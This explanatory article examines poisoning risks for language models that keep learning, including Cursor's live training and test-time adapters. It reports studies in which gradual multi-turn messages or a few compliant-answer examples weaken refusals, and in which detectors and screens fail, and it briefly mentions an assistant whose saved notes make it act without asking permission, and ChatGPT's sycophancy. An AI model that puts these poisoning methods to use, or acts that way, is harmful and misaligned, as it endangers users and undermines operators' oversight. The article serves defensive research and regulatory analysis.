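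In their post about improving Composer, Jackson and colleagues don't discuss users who try to poison the model. The table lists the limits that appear in the post.

| Limit | In the March 2026 post |
|---|---|
| Evaluation gate | Test suites, including CursorBench, before each release |
| Monitoring after release | Yes; it revealed the fall in editing |
| Time between updates | About five hours, which Cursor wants short so that the feedback comes from the current model |
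| Intake screening | The old rule that discarded invalid tool calls; no screen for hostile users mentioned |
| Scope | A shared model; Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations |
| Staged release | An A/B test, mentioned for the gains it measured |
| Cap on each account's contribution | Not mentioned |
| Magnitude cap or total drift cap | Not mentioned |
| Tests for poisoning | Not mentioned |
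| Rollback | Not mentioned |

Cursor may use any of the limits that the post doesn't mention. A company has good reason to keep its defences private, because attackers could read about them too.

Other statements hint at two of them. Cursor used a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which can act as a soft cap on drift, in Composer 2's simulated training, but it doesn't say whether live training uses one. Cassano says that updates from live use have to be "very large steps", but it is unclear whether he means the amount of data in each update or the size of the change to the weights.

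The amount of data gives some protection, though less than "billions of tokens" suggests. If a cycle uses two billion tokens and an average session contains 20,000, the batch holds 100,000 sessions, and 100 hostile ones make up 0.1 per cent. If sessions average 200,000 tokens, the batch holds only 10,000 sessions, and the same 100 make up 1 per cent.

Longer sessions may also have more influence on training. In simulated training, Cursor applies the final reward to every token that Composer produced in a session and doesn't adjust for length. If live training works the same way, an attacker could gain influence by giving Composer longer tasks, and a cap on each account would need to limit tokens as well as sessions.

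Customers can keep all their data out of training by turning on Cursor's Privacy Mode, according to a September 2026 version of Cursor's terms quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. If Privacy Mode is off, the company may use their prompts, code and editing actions.

Excluding Privacy Mode data from training protects customers but may make poisoning easier, since an attacker will leave Privacy Mode off. Suppose attackers make up 1 per cent of use, and 70 per cent of honest use has Privacy Mode on. The attackers' share of the training data is then 1/(1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.3 per cent.

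### Release speed and the time a fault takes to show

A five-hour cycle is usually long enough to learn whether users kept Composer's edits, but some faults take far longer to appear. OpenAI needed about two days after the full release to recognise ChatGPT's sycophancy, even with hundreds of millions of users. Code that skips a security check can run normally, so the programmer keeps it and doesn't complain. Training on those reactions rewards the code until somebody exploits the flaw months later.

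The number of further versions users receive before a fault shows equals the time the fault takes to show divided by the time between releases. The last column roughly matches the pace of GPT‑4o's major updates.

| Time until the fault is clear | Release every 5 hours | Every week | Every 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 days | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 days | 144 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 months | 878 | 26 | 2 |

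OpenAI could return to the version just before the update. With a five-hour cycle, each new version starts from the weights of the last one and learns from reactions to its output. If a fault takes three days to show, the operator has to go back about fifteen versions and loses whatever the model learned from honest users during that time.

The operator must also find the version that introduced the fault. If a test can reveal the fault, the quickest way is to run it on the middle version and keep halving the range, which takes about four runs for 14 versions and eight for 144. This works less well if the fault grew gradually, because no single version introduced it.

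Storing so many versions is affordable. Dzhulgakov estimates that a full copy of Composer's weights takes up about a terabyte, and the changes from one training step perhaps a twentieth of that. If the changes between releases are about the same size, storing 144 versions would take one full copy and roughly seven terabytes of changes.

Fireworks usually sends new weights to a distant data centre in under a minute, and the servers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load them. Cassano says live training uses the same technology. Neither he nor Dzhulgakov describes a rollback, but Cursor could probably restore an old version much faster than OpenAI did, and most of the delay would come from recognising the fault.

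Cursor tries to train only on feedback about the current version, which helps after a rollback because old poisoned sessions should rarely enter later updates. The attacker would have to send new ones, and could do so unless Cursor had also blocked the attacker's accounts or fixed the weakness.

With *staged release*, an operator gives a new version to a small group first and extends it to everybody only after a waiting period. The wait has to be long enough for the fault to occur. Suppose a fault appears in one request in 100,000, and the first group sends 10,000 requests an hour. The chance of its appearing at least once in *N* requests is

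$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^N.$$

The chance that the fault appears at least once reaches 95 per cent at about 300,000 requests, or 30 hours. After five hours, it is only 39 per cent. Even when the fault appears, somebody has to recognise and report it. A planted response to a phrase that only the attacker knows would probably never appear during the trial, however long it lasted.

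Waiting conflicts with Cursor's need for fresh feedback. If only 5 per cent of users had the newest version, collecting the same amount of data about it would take twenty times as long. If collection now takes three of the five hours, it would then take 60 hours.

An operator could instead train quickly on a small group of users and give everyone else only versions that have been in use for a week. Most users would then get improvements a week late, and the quick training would have smaller batches and noisier updates.

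How the operator chooses the first group also matters. OpenAI's idea of asking for volunteers should attract people willing to give detailed feedback, but attackers can volunteer too. If an attacker has 500 accounts and the operator picks one user in a hundred at random, about five of those accounts get in. If the operator takes volunteers instead, all 500 could get in, and they would make up 5 per cent of a group of 10,000.

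Cassano said that Cursor was still trying to shorten its cycle while it worked out the best training settings, but would eventually have to lengthen it. As agents take on tasks that last for hours, users will judge the results later, and each update will have to wait for those judgments. That would leave more time to notice faults between releases, although a hidden security flaw would still go unnoticed for longer than any cycle measured in hours.

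## Models that update during a conversation

Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves time to test each version of Composer before release. With test-time learning, a language model can change after every message, and the user's next message goes straight to the changed model. In one form, the service trains a small adapter on each message and discards it when the session ends. The adapter affects only that user's answers, whereas the votes in Hillel and colleagues' experiment changed the model for everybody.

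The evidence on poisoning comes from research systems. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski found no commercial interface designed for this kind of learning, so they ran some of the tests in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) on a service meant for ordinary fine-tuning.

### How a question becomes training data

Models often do worse on specialised vocabulary, such as medical terms, and on dialects. Examples with correct answers are expensive to collect, but users' questions arrive anyway. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, therefore trained an adapter on the questions alone. Training lowers the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts each next token of the question. For a question *x* of *n* tokens,

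$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20.

Learning to predict a question can help with the answer because the model uses the same weights for both. A small training step of size η on question *x* changes the log-probability of answer *y* by about

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x).$$

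The answer becomes more likely when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Hu and colleagues found that the gradients did so, or at least did not conflict, in 395 of 400 batches of questions and answers. They report that the method improved performance on specialised subjects by at least 20 per cent.

The formula also applies to harmful answers. If a user sends text that closely resembles a harmful request, training the model on that text may make it more likely to comply with the request.

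### The same messages with updates on and off

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, tested this with four openly available models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 100 harmful goals, they had another language model write twelve messages in advance. The first message was harmless, the next ten moved gradually towards the goal, and the last asked for it.

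The service answered each message and then took one training step on it, using Hu and colleagues' method. It never trained on its own answers. After eleven updates, it answered the final request, which it had not trained on. As a control, the researchers sent the same messages to the same models with updates switched off.

A separate model scored each final answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success for the attacker. Its ratings matched human labels on 192 of the 200 answers checked. People had labelled the other eight harmless, but the model had rated them harmful.

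| Model | One answer, updates off → on | Best of ten, updates off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 72% | 67% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% → 63% | 69% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% → 31% | 20% → 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% → 23% | 19% → 43% |

"Best of ten" means that at least one of ten further answers to the final request succeeded, as might happen if a user kept regenerating the answer. On average, updates raised the attacker's success rate by 13 percentage points on one answer and 22 points on the best of ten. Each figure is uncertain by several points because there were only 100 goals, but success rose on every model.

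Each update was a single small step. The training algorithm, AdamW, rescales its steps so that an unusually surprising message can't move the adapter much further than other messages do. This roughly caps the size of each update, yet eleven updates were enough to weaken the models' refusals.

### Which text caused the rise

In a further test, Feng and colleagues kept the attacker's messages in the conversation but trained the adapter on different text. These are averages over the four models:

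| Text used for the updates | One answer | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 43.8% |
| The attacker's own messages | 47.3% | 66.0% |
| Harmless questions on the same topic | 33.8% | 43.5% |
| Harmful messages about another goal | 34.5% | 48.3% |
| Harmless instructions on other topics | 31.8% | 43.5% |

Updating alone therefore did little to weaken the models. Most of the rise in attack success occurred only when the text was both harmful and about the attacker's goal. Results for individual models were less consistent, and replacement text raised or lowered attack success by up to 11 points.

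Two other published attacks avoid openly harmful text until late in the conversation, or approach the goal through seemingly harmless questions. Updates did not consistently help either attack. Switching off learning would still leave Gemma vulnerable to one of them, which uses analogies. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time with updates off, compared with 23 per cent for the poisoning attack with updates on.

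The researchers also tested the adapter without the conversation, using Qwen3-8B. When they sent only the final request, the original model complied 1 per cent of the time and the updated model 8 per cent. Taking the best of ten attempts, the rates were 5 and 35 per cent. The attack had therefore changed the parameters enough to raise compliance even without the earlier messages.

The conversation also carried some of the effect. When the researchers kept the conversation from a session with updates but restored the original adapter, the attacker's best-of-ten success rate was 80 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when updates had been off throughout. The updates had probably made some earlier answers more compliant, and those answers remained in the conversation. An operator who discovers an attack partway through therefore needs to clear the conversation as well as restore the original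 adapter.

### What a narrow scope protects

The adapter had little effect on other harmful requests. With the adapter but no conversation, Qwen3-8B complied with the final requests from the other 99 goals 2.1 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent without the adapter. Feng and colleagues reported this only for single answers, and the adapter's effect on its own goal was much larger when they took the best of ten answers.

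Discarding the adapter at the end of a session also automatically rolls back any poisoning, even if nobody has noticed the attack. The attacker then has to start again in the next session. As long as the service keeps sessions separate, other users never receive the poisoned adapter.

Limiting the scope of an update doesn't stop attackers who want a harmful answer for themselves. Someone seeking dangerous instructions can copy them before the service deletes the adapter, and may then use them to hurt other people.

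Antonelli and colleagues tested an even narrower scope, in which the service restored the original weights after every answer. In the mildest version, the model trained only on the harmful request it was about to answer. Average success on the best of ten rose from 4 to 17 per cent, but the effect varied with the model and the number of training steps. Qwen3 8B's success rate rose from 0 to 16 per cent after one step but was only 2 per cent after ten. Qwen3 32B never exceeded 2 per cent.

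Letting users supply the training examples was far more dangerous. When the researchers trained models on five harmful requests, each paired with the opening of a compliant answer, average success reached 95 per cent. Through the commercial fine-tuning service, this attack made a 120-billion-parameter model comply with every harmful request at least once in ten attempts. The researchers put the cost at less than two dollars. Training on the request alone through the same service had no effect.

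Such heavy training on a few examples sometimes produced gibberish or an agreeable opening with nothing after it. Automatic judges often classified these answers as harmful, so the researchers added a check to exclude them from the success rates.

### Screening each message

Feng and colleagues also tested intake screening. A safety classifier called Qwen3Guard checked each of the first eleven messages separately, and the service ended the session when the classifier flagged one. The classifier flagged all 100 attacks before the final request, on average at about the seventh message.

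They report no false alarm rate for this screen, and used their 400 ordinary conversations to test a different safeguard. Even a low error rate can add up over a conversation. If a screen wrongly flagged one harmless message in 100, independently each time, it would end about 10 per cent of harmless conversations within eleven messages.

An operator could instead answer a flagged message as usual but not train on it, so that a false alarm would lose one training update rather than the whole conversation. A user could still persuade the model within the conversation, as often happened with updates off. Any earlier unflagged messages would also have already trained the adapter, and nobody measured how much harm those updates did on their own.

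The researchers also did not test attempts to evade the screen. The attacker's messages were written in advance and did not change in response to the service's answers or the classifier. Replacing those messages with harmless text on the same topic removed almost all of the effect, which suggests that evading the screen would weaken the attack. But the researchers had not designed the replacement text to poison the model. An attacker might find messages that look harmless to the classifier and still push the adapter in a harmful direction.

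### Checking what an update did

A second safeguard looks at the updated parameters instead of the messages. Antonelli and colleagues designed a detector for which the operator keeps a secret set of 100 harmful requests, each with the opening of a compliant answer. After an update, the software measures how far the perplexity of each reference answer has fallen. It then calculates

$$d = \frac{\text{average fall}}{\text{standard deviation of the falls}}$$

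and flags the update if *d* exceeds a threshold. The detector caught every attack in their final tests, which used the five training examples, and wrongly flagged at most 2 per cent of harmless updates.

The detector failed against the gradual attack. Feng and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, comparing the adapter at the start of each session with the adapter after eleven updates. At the original threshold of 0.77, it flagged none of the 100 attacks, 73 of which succeeded. Setting a new threshold from a sample of these sessions did not help. Feng and colleagues did not test the detector on the other three models.

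The formula helps explain the failure. Suppose an update lowers the perplexity of one of the 100 reference answers by a large amount, *f*, and leaves the others unchanged. The average fall is *f*/100 and the standard deviation is about *f*/10, so *d* is about 0.1 however large *f* is. For *d* to reach 0.77, about 38 answers would have to change by the same amount. Antonelli and colleagues' attack taught a general habit of agreeing, which affects many answers at once, but the gradual attack mainly affected the behaviour it targeted.

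A larger reference set wouldn't solve this problem, because averaging hid the change. The set probably already contained the attacker's goal, since the attackers' goals and the reference answers both came from JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful behaviours.

The researchers then scored every update separately and used the highest score in each session. At the original threshold, the detector flagged 80 per cent of attacks but also 81 per cent of ordinary conversations, partly because a harmless session had eleven chances to exceed the threshold. With a stricter threshold, it flagged 6 of 50 attacks and 5 of 200 ordinary conversations in the half of the data kept for testing.

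### Previewing an update before applying it

Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, developed a defence that acts before an update takes effect. They were dealing with models that somebody had poisoned before release. Such a model behaves safely at first, but further training on harmless data activates the hidden behaviour. Their method, called Lookahead Defense, works as follows:

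1. Before training, the software records the model's responses to 50 harmful requests. The same model also writes a harmless version of each request.
2. Before each update, the software calculates a trial version of the model that approximates the update's effect.
3. Using eight of the 50 examples, it checks whether the recorded response has become less likely for the harmful request, or more likely for the harmless version. The second change could mean that the model is starting to refuse too much.
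4. If it finds neither change, training continues normally. Otherwise, it adds a penalty that steers the update away from the change.

The software minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \mu \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\max(0,\delta_i)+\max(0,\tilde\delta_i)\big].$$

Here *L*_task is the ordinary training loss, *n* is the number of examples checked, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The number δ_i measures how much less likely the recorded response has become for harmful request *i*, and δ̃_i measures how much more likely it has become for the harmless version.

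This formula addresses two weaknesses in other limits. Negative changes count as zero, so an improvement on one request can't cancel damage on another. The software also measures every change from the model as it was before training began, so damage from many small updates adds up in the penalty. The penalty therefore acts as a soft cap on total drift, measured by behaviour instead of distance between weights.

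In three language models, the defence reduced the rate of harmful responses after training from as much as 92.5 per cent to at most 2 per cent. In AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails, it reduced the rate of harmful actions from as much as 93.9 per cent to at most 14.2 per cent. With the defence, one of the language models refused 2 per cent of harmless requests in a test for excessive caution, compared with 44 per cent when the researchers simply mixed the safety examples into its training data.

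The protection also lasted through three training jobs in a row. After those jobs, one model gave harmful responses 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent without the defence. Each step took 3.16 seconds with this defence and 2.71 to 2.98 seconds with four others.

Lee and colleagues did not test live conversations or attackers who choose each update. Fifty recorded requests might not include anything close to a new attacker's goal, and in the gradual attack, the adapter weakened one refusal while hardly affecting others. Most of the records also have to be sound. Replacing half the records with harmful examples raised one screenshot-based agent's rate of harmful actions from 6.4 to 49.1 per cent. A chat service would need to make its records before any user could influence the model.

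### If the service kept or shared the adapters

If a service kept each user's adapter between sessions, it would retain what the model had learned, but an attacker's progress would also carry over. In the screening test, attackers sent an average of between five and six messages before the first flag. If the service trained on those messages and kept the adapter, ten sessions that each ended at the first flag would produce about 55 updates. Nobody has tested whether these early, milder messages would eventually weaken the model.

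Stored information can also cause problems without an attacker. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, studied an assistant that keeps notes between sessions. Simulated everyday conversations led it to save notes that made it less likely to ask permission, or more willing to act alone. By the researchers' measure of harm, these conversations were about as damaging as similar ones containing a planted instruction. Checking every change to the notes and undoing dangerous ones reduced the harm score almost to zero, but raised many false alarms. The same check would be harder for an adapter, which can't be read like a note.

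Sharing one adapter among users would remove the protection that a narrow scope gives them. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) give some idea of what could follow in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, a model answers each question 64 times and treats the most common answer as correct, and training rewards answers that match it. Each update carries over to later questions, and their runs had no penalty for drifting from the original model.

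The researchers mixed harmful requests into a set of maths problems. The model became less likely to comply with similar requests in 13 of 15 combinations of model and request set, and more likely in only one. They argue that the method strengthens whatever behaviour is already most common. But one model that had complied with 74 per cent of one set of requests ended at 0 per cent. This is probably because refusals tend to end in the same words, as the researchers also suggest. If 40 attempts comply in 40 different ways and 24 refuse identically, the refusal wins the vote.

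Mixing harmless instructions into the maths problems had the opposite effect, making all five models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In one model, the rate rose from 4 to 20 per cent. Harmless text had only a small effect on session adapters, perhaps because training here ran for 350 steps instead of 11 and rewarded the model's own answers.

A deliberate attack, in which each prompt combined a harmful request with a maths problem, had an even stronger effect. Llama-3-8B's compliance with another set of harmful requests rose from about 1 to 45 per cent, and its accuracy in maths fell to 3.3 per cent. The researchers tried a simple filter that gave no reward unless the winning answer was a number. It worked when harmful requests arrived separately, but the combined prompts got past it because the answer to the maths problem was a number.

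## What EU and US rules require of systems that keep learning

Some AI systems must pass a safety assessment before companies can sell them. If such a system keeps learning, it soon differs from the version that passed. Requiring a new assessment after every update would make weekly learning impractical, but ignoring updates would make the first assessment nearly worthless. The European Union and the United States both let developers describe future changes in the first assessment and then make them without a new one.

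### Which systems the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or helping the police. Others, including many medical devices, are products or safety components of products that need outside checks under the safety laws listed in Annex I. A general chatbot or coding assistant usually belongs to neither group, so the Act's rules on continued learning don't normally apply to systems like Tay, ChatGPT or Cursor's Composer.

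The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The recital that explains this exemption doesn't mention systems that keep learning. A developer could argue that new weights leave the design unchanged because the learning process is part of the design, though a regulator could reply that enough new weights amount to a different system.

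### Feedback loops and poisoning in Article 15

For high-risk systems that continue to learn, the European Commission's online text of *Article 15* requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Suppose a system recommends doses that are slightly too low for heavier patients, and nurses accept them without checking. If the system treats each acceptance as confirmation, training strengthens the error even without an attacker.

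The article also requires high-risk systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to alter the systems' behaviour. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attempts to poison the training data.

The article doesn't say whether somebody with a valid account can count as an unauthorised third party. A nurse, for example, may have permission to submit corrections but not to sabotage the system. The article's specific mention of data poisoning suggests that developers should prepare for such a person anyway. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

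### Planned changes and substantial modifications

Two other provisions, the European Commission's *Article 3* and *Article 43*, determine when a changed system needs a new assessment. It needs one after a "substantial modification", which is a change that meets both of these conditions:

- The developer's first assessment did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the developer had the system assessed.

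Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn, or to its performance, is not a substantial modification if the developer determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which explains the rule, adds that the first assessment must also have covered the change.

A developer can't know in advance what users will teach a system, so it can only specify the kind of change and set limits on it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, interprets the Act to mean that changes from online learning may avoid a new assessment if the developer anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. The Act doesn't prescribe how to set those limits, but caps on total drift and evaluation gates would be obvious ways.

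The value of advance approval depends on who gives it. In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment and education, developers assess their own systems. A company that sells recruitment software can therefore approve its own plan for future learning, although authorities may investigate later. Makers of medical devices follow the assessment procedure in medical device safety law, which often involves an independent body.

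The rules for medical devices may still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product safety laws already give equivalent protection. Where they do, parts of the AI Act, possibly including Article 15, need not apply in full.

### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before manufacturers may sell them. A manufacturer that later changes a device may have to apply again. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA authorise particular changes as part of the first application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) reports that the agency published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

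The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The methods it will use to develop, test and release them.
3. An assessment of their effects on the device.

The second part lets the FDA approve a change before anyone knows its exact result, because the FDA can judge whether the proposed tests would catch a dangerous version. The third part should show what could go wrong and how the methods would deal with it.

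The FDA's guidance applies to all three main routes to the US market, from devices that resemble existing products to those that need the fullest review. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, it also explains what the manufacturer must put on the label, how its quality system must handle updates, and when a change still needs a new application. The main difference from the EU's rules for recruitment software is that a government agency reviews the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it.

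### A hospital chatbot that learns every week

A hypothetical chatbot recommends medicine doses to doctors and nurses. Staff can correct its answers, and each week its maker trains an adapter on the corrections. This example assumes that the chatbot counts as a medical device in both the EU and the US, that it needs outside review, and that the EU requirements already apply.

The company's plan allows weekly training on corrections about medicines the chatbot already covers. Before each release, the company tests the new version on 2,000 questions written by pharmacists. The original version answered 96 per cent correctly, and the plan requires every later version to reach at least 95 per cent. The plan also allows the company to restore any earlier version that passed.

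| Update | Under the EU AI Act | Under the FDA's system |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly training; the new version scores 95.8% | No new assessment | No new application |
| Weekly training; the new version scores 94% | Outside the planned limits; probably a new assessment if the company still wants to release it | Not covered by the plan |
| Return to last month's version | No new assessment | No new application |
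| A newer base model, which the plan doesn't mention | New assessment if the change affects compliance | Not covered; the company must check whether it needs a new application |
| Answering patients directly instead of staff | New assessment, because the purpose has changed | Not covered; probably a new application |

Under the EU's general guidance on product rules, which CERRE summarises, a company doing a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect. If the hospital opened the chatbot to patients without the company's involvement, the hospital would probably take on the provider's legal duties.

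An update that satisfies the plan can still cause problems in other systems that rely on the updated one. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of an operation and others use that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. A planned update improves the estimates for elderly patients. The other systems then receive scores outside the range on which their makers tested them, and may perform worse although nobody has changed them. If other software used the chatbot's recommendations, the company would need to test that software with each new version of the chatbot.

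Poisoned data could get through the same gap. Suppose somebody uses a stolen login to submit twelve corrections that double the maximum dose of a rare drug, and the chatbot learns the false dose. The test score would fall by only 0.05 percentage points if one question covers that drug, and not at all if none does. The change would look like a planned update, so no outside reviewer would see it before release. The company might still have breached Article 15 by failing to protect the training data. It could reduce the danger by requiring a pharmacist to confirm any correction that raises a maximum dose.

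Under EU rules, the company would have to keep technical documentation that describes the planned changes and includes a plan for monitoring the chatbot in use. According to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, this monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. The company would also have to report serious incidents, such as a malfunction that led to a death.

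To show that each update followed the plan, the company would also need more detailed records:

- the corrections it used and rejected, and the accounts that sent them
- a copy of each week's adapter
- the test results, and the name of the person who approved the release
- the dates on which each hospital used each version

If a pharmacist reported a wrong dose in May, the company could use these records to find the first version of the system that gave it, the patients who might have received it, and the user account that taught it.

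### Fixed numbers or the developer's own

Articles 15 and 43 of the EU AI Act set no numerical cap on the size of an update, total drift or the number of contributions one user may make, and no minimum time between updates. The FDA's summary of its guidance gives no such figures either. Under both sets of rules, the developer proposes the limits.

Fixed numbers would make the rules easier to predict and enforce. An inspector could check the chatbot's records for any account that had exceeded its allowance. But developers have a reason to set generous limits, because a broad plan lets them release more updates without review. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice for the developer. Where the developer also assesses its own system, nobody outside the company has to approve that choice before release.

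It is hard to choose one legal limit that suits different systems. Suppose the law allowed each person ten corrections a week. In a hospital where 500 people used their full allowance, each person would supply 0.2 per cent of the corrections. In a clinic where eight people did, that share would be 12.5 per cent. In either place, ten corrections could be all the training data on a rare drug. Research on poisoning hasn't established one safe number either. A legal cap on changes to the weights would be even harder to justify, because the size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

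CERRE accepts that numerical thresholds, on performance for example, could make the rules more predictable, but warns that they shouldn't favour one technology over another. It also wants the EU to avoid rigid criteria that could soon become outdated. Companies that support CERRE's work would benefit from that flexibility, but the clinic example suggests its concern is reasonable.

The law could instead require developers to state their own numbers and justify them. Article 15 already has a similar rule for accuracy, under which developers choose suitable measures and must declare the levels in the instructions for use. If developers also had to declare a cap on drift and a limit per user, hospitals could compare products, and reviewers could ask why one company set limits ten times higher than another's. This would work less well where developers assess themselves, because there might be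 no reviewer.

The numbers need a fixed baseline, whoever chooses them, because small permitted declines could otherwise add up. The accuracy declared under Article 15 could serve as that baseline, since the article also requires consistent performance throughout the system's life. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, although this would add to companies' costs.

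### Whether an early test can describe a later system

In an opinion article in Mint, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal argues that continual learning undermines safety testing before release, because if a model's weights keep changing, a test can show only what the model could do on the day it was tested. The partner adds that regulators often use a model's size, or the computing power used to train it, as a rough guide to its abilities. A small model that kept learning could become far more capable while staying below any threshold based on these measures.

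This is a strong objection to relying on a single test, but a weaker one to the hospital's plan, because the company tests every weekly version and each stays fixed until the next. The first assessment then has to establish whether the company's method of making and checking updates is sound. A reviewer could check this by asking the company to run a year of simulated corrections, some of them hostile, through the whole process before launch.

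The objection is more serious for a model that changes after every message. Nobody could run 2,000 questions between a nurse's message and the chatbot's reply. The developer could test many simulated conversations in advance, but an attacker might find one unlike any of them. A promise to discard the adapter after each session would be easier to assess, but it wouldn't make the answers during a session safe.

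The *Mint* article proposes dealing with the remaining risk through liability. Developers would have to build safety measures that survive continued learning, but would then not be responsible for what users teach the model. The organisations that use the model would be liable for any harm, whatever precautions they had taken. The article compares this to electricity, where the supplier's responsibility ends at the household meter.

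That division would suit a law firm that trained its own copy of a model on its own files. It suits the hospital chatbot poorly because the hospital's staff write the corrections, but the company decides how to screen them, how far they may change the model and which tests the updated model must pass. The hospital would be liable for a poisoned update even though only the company could have limited its effect.
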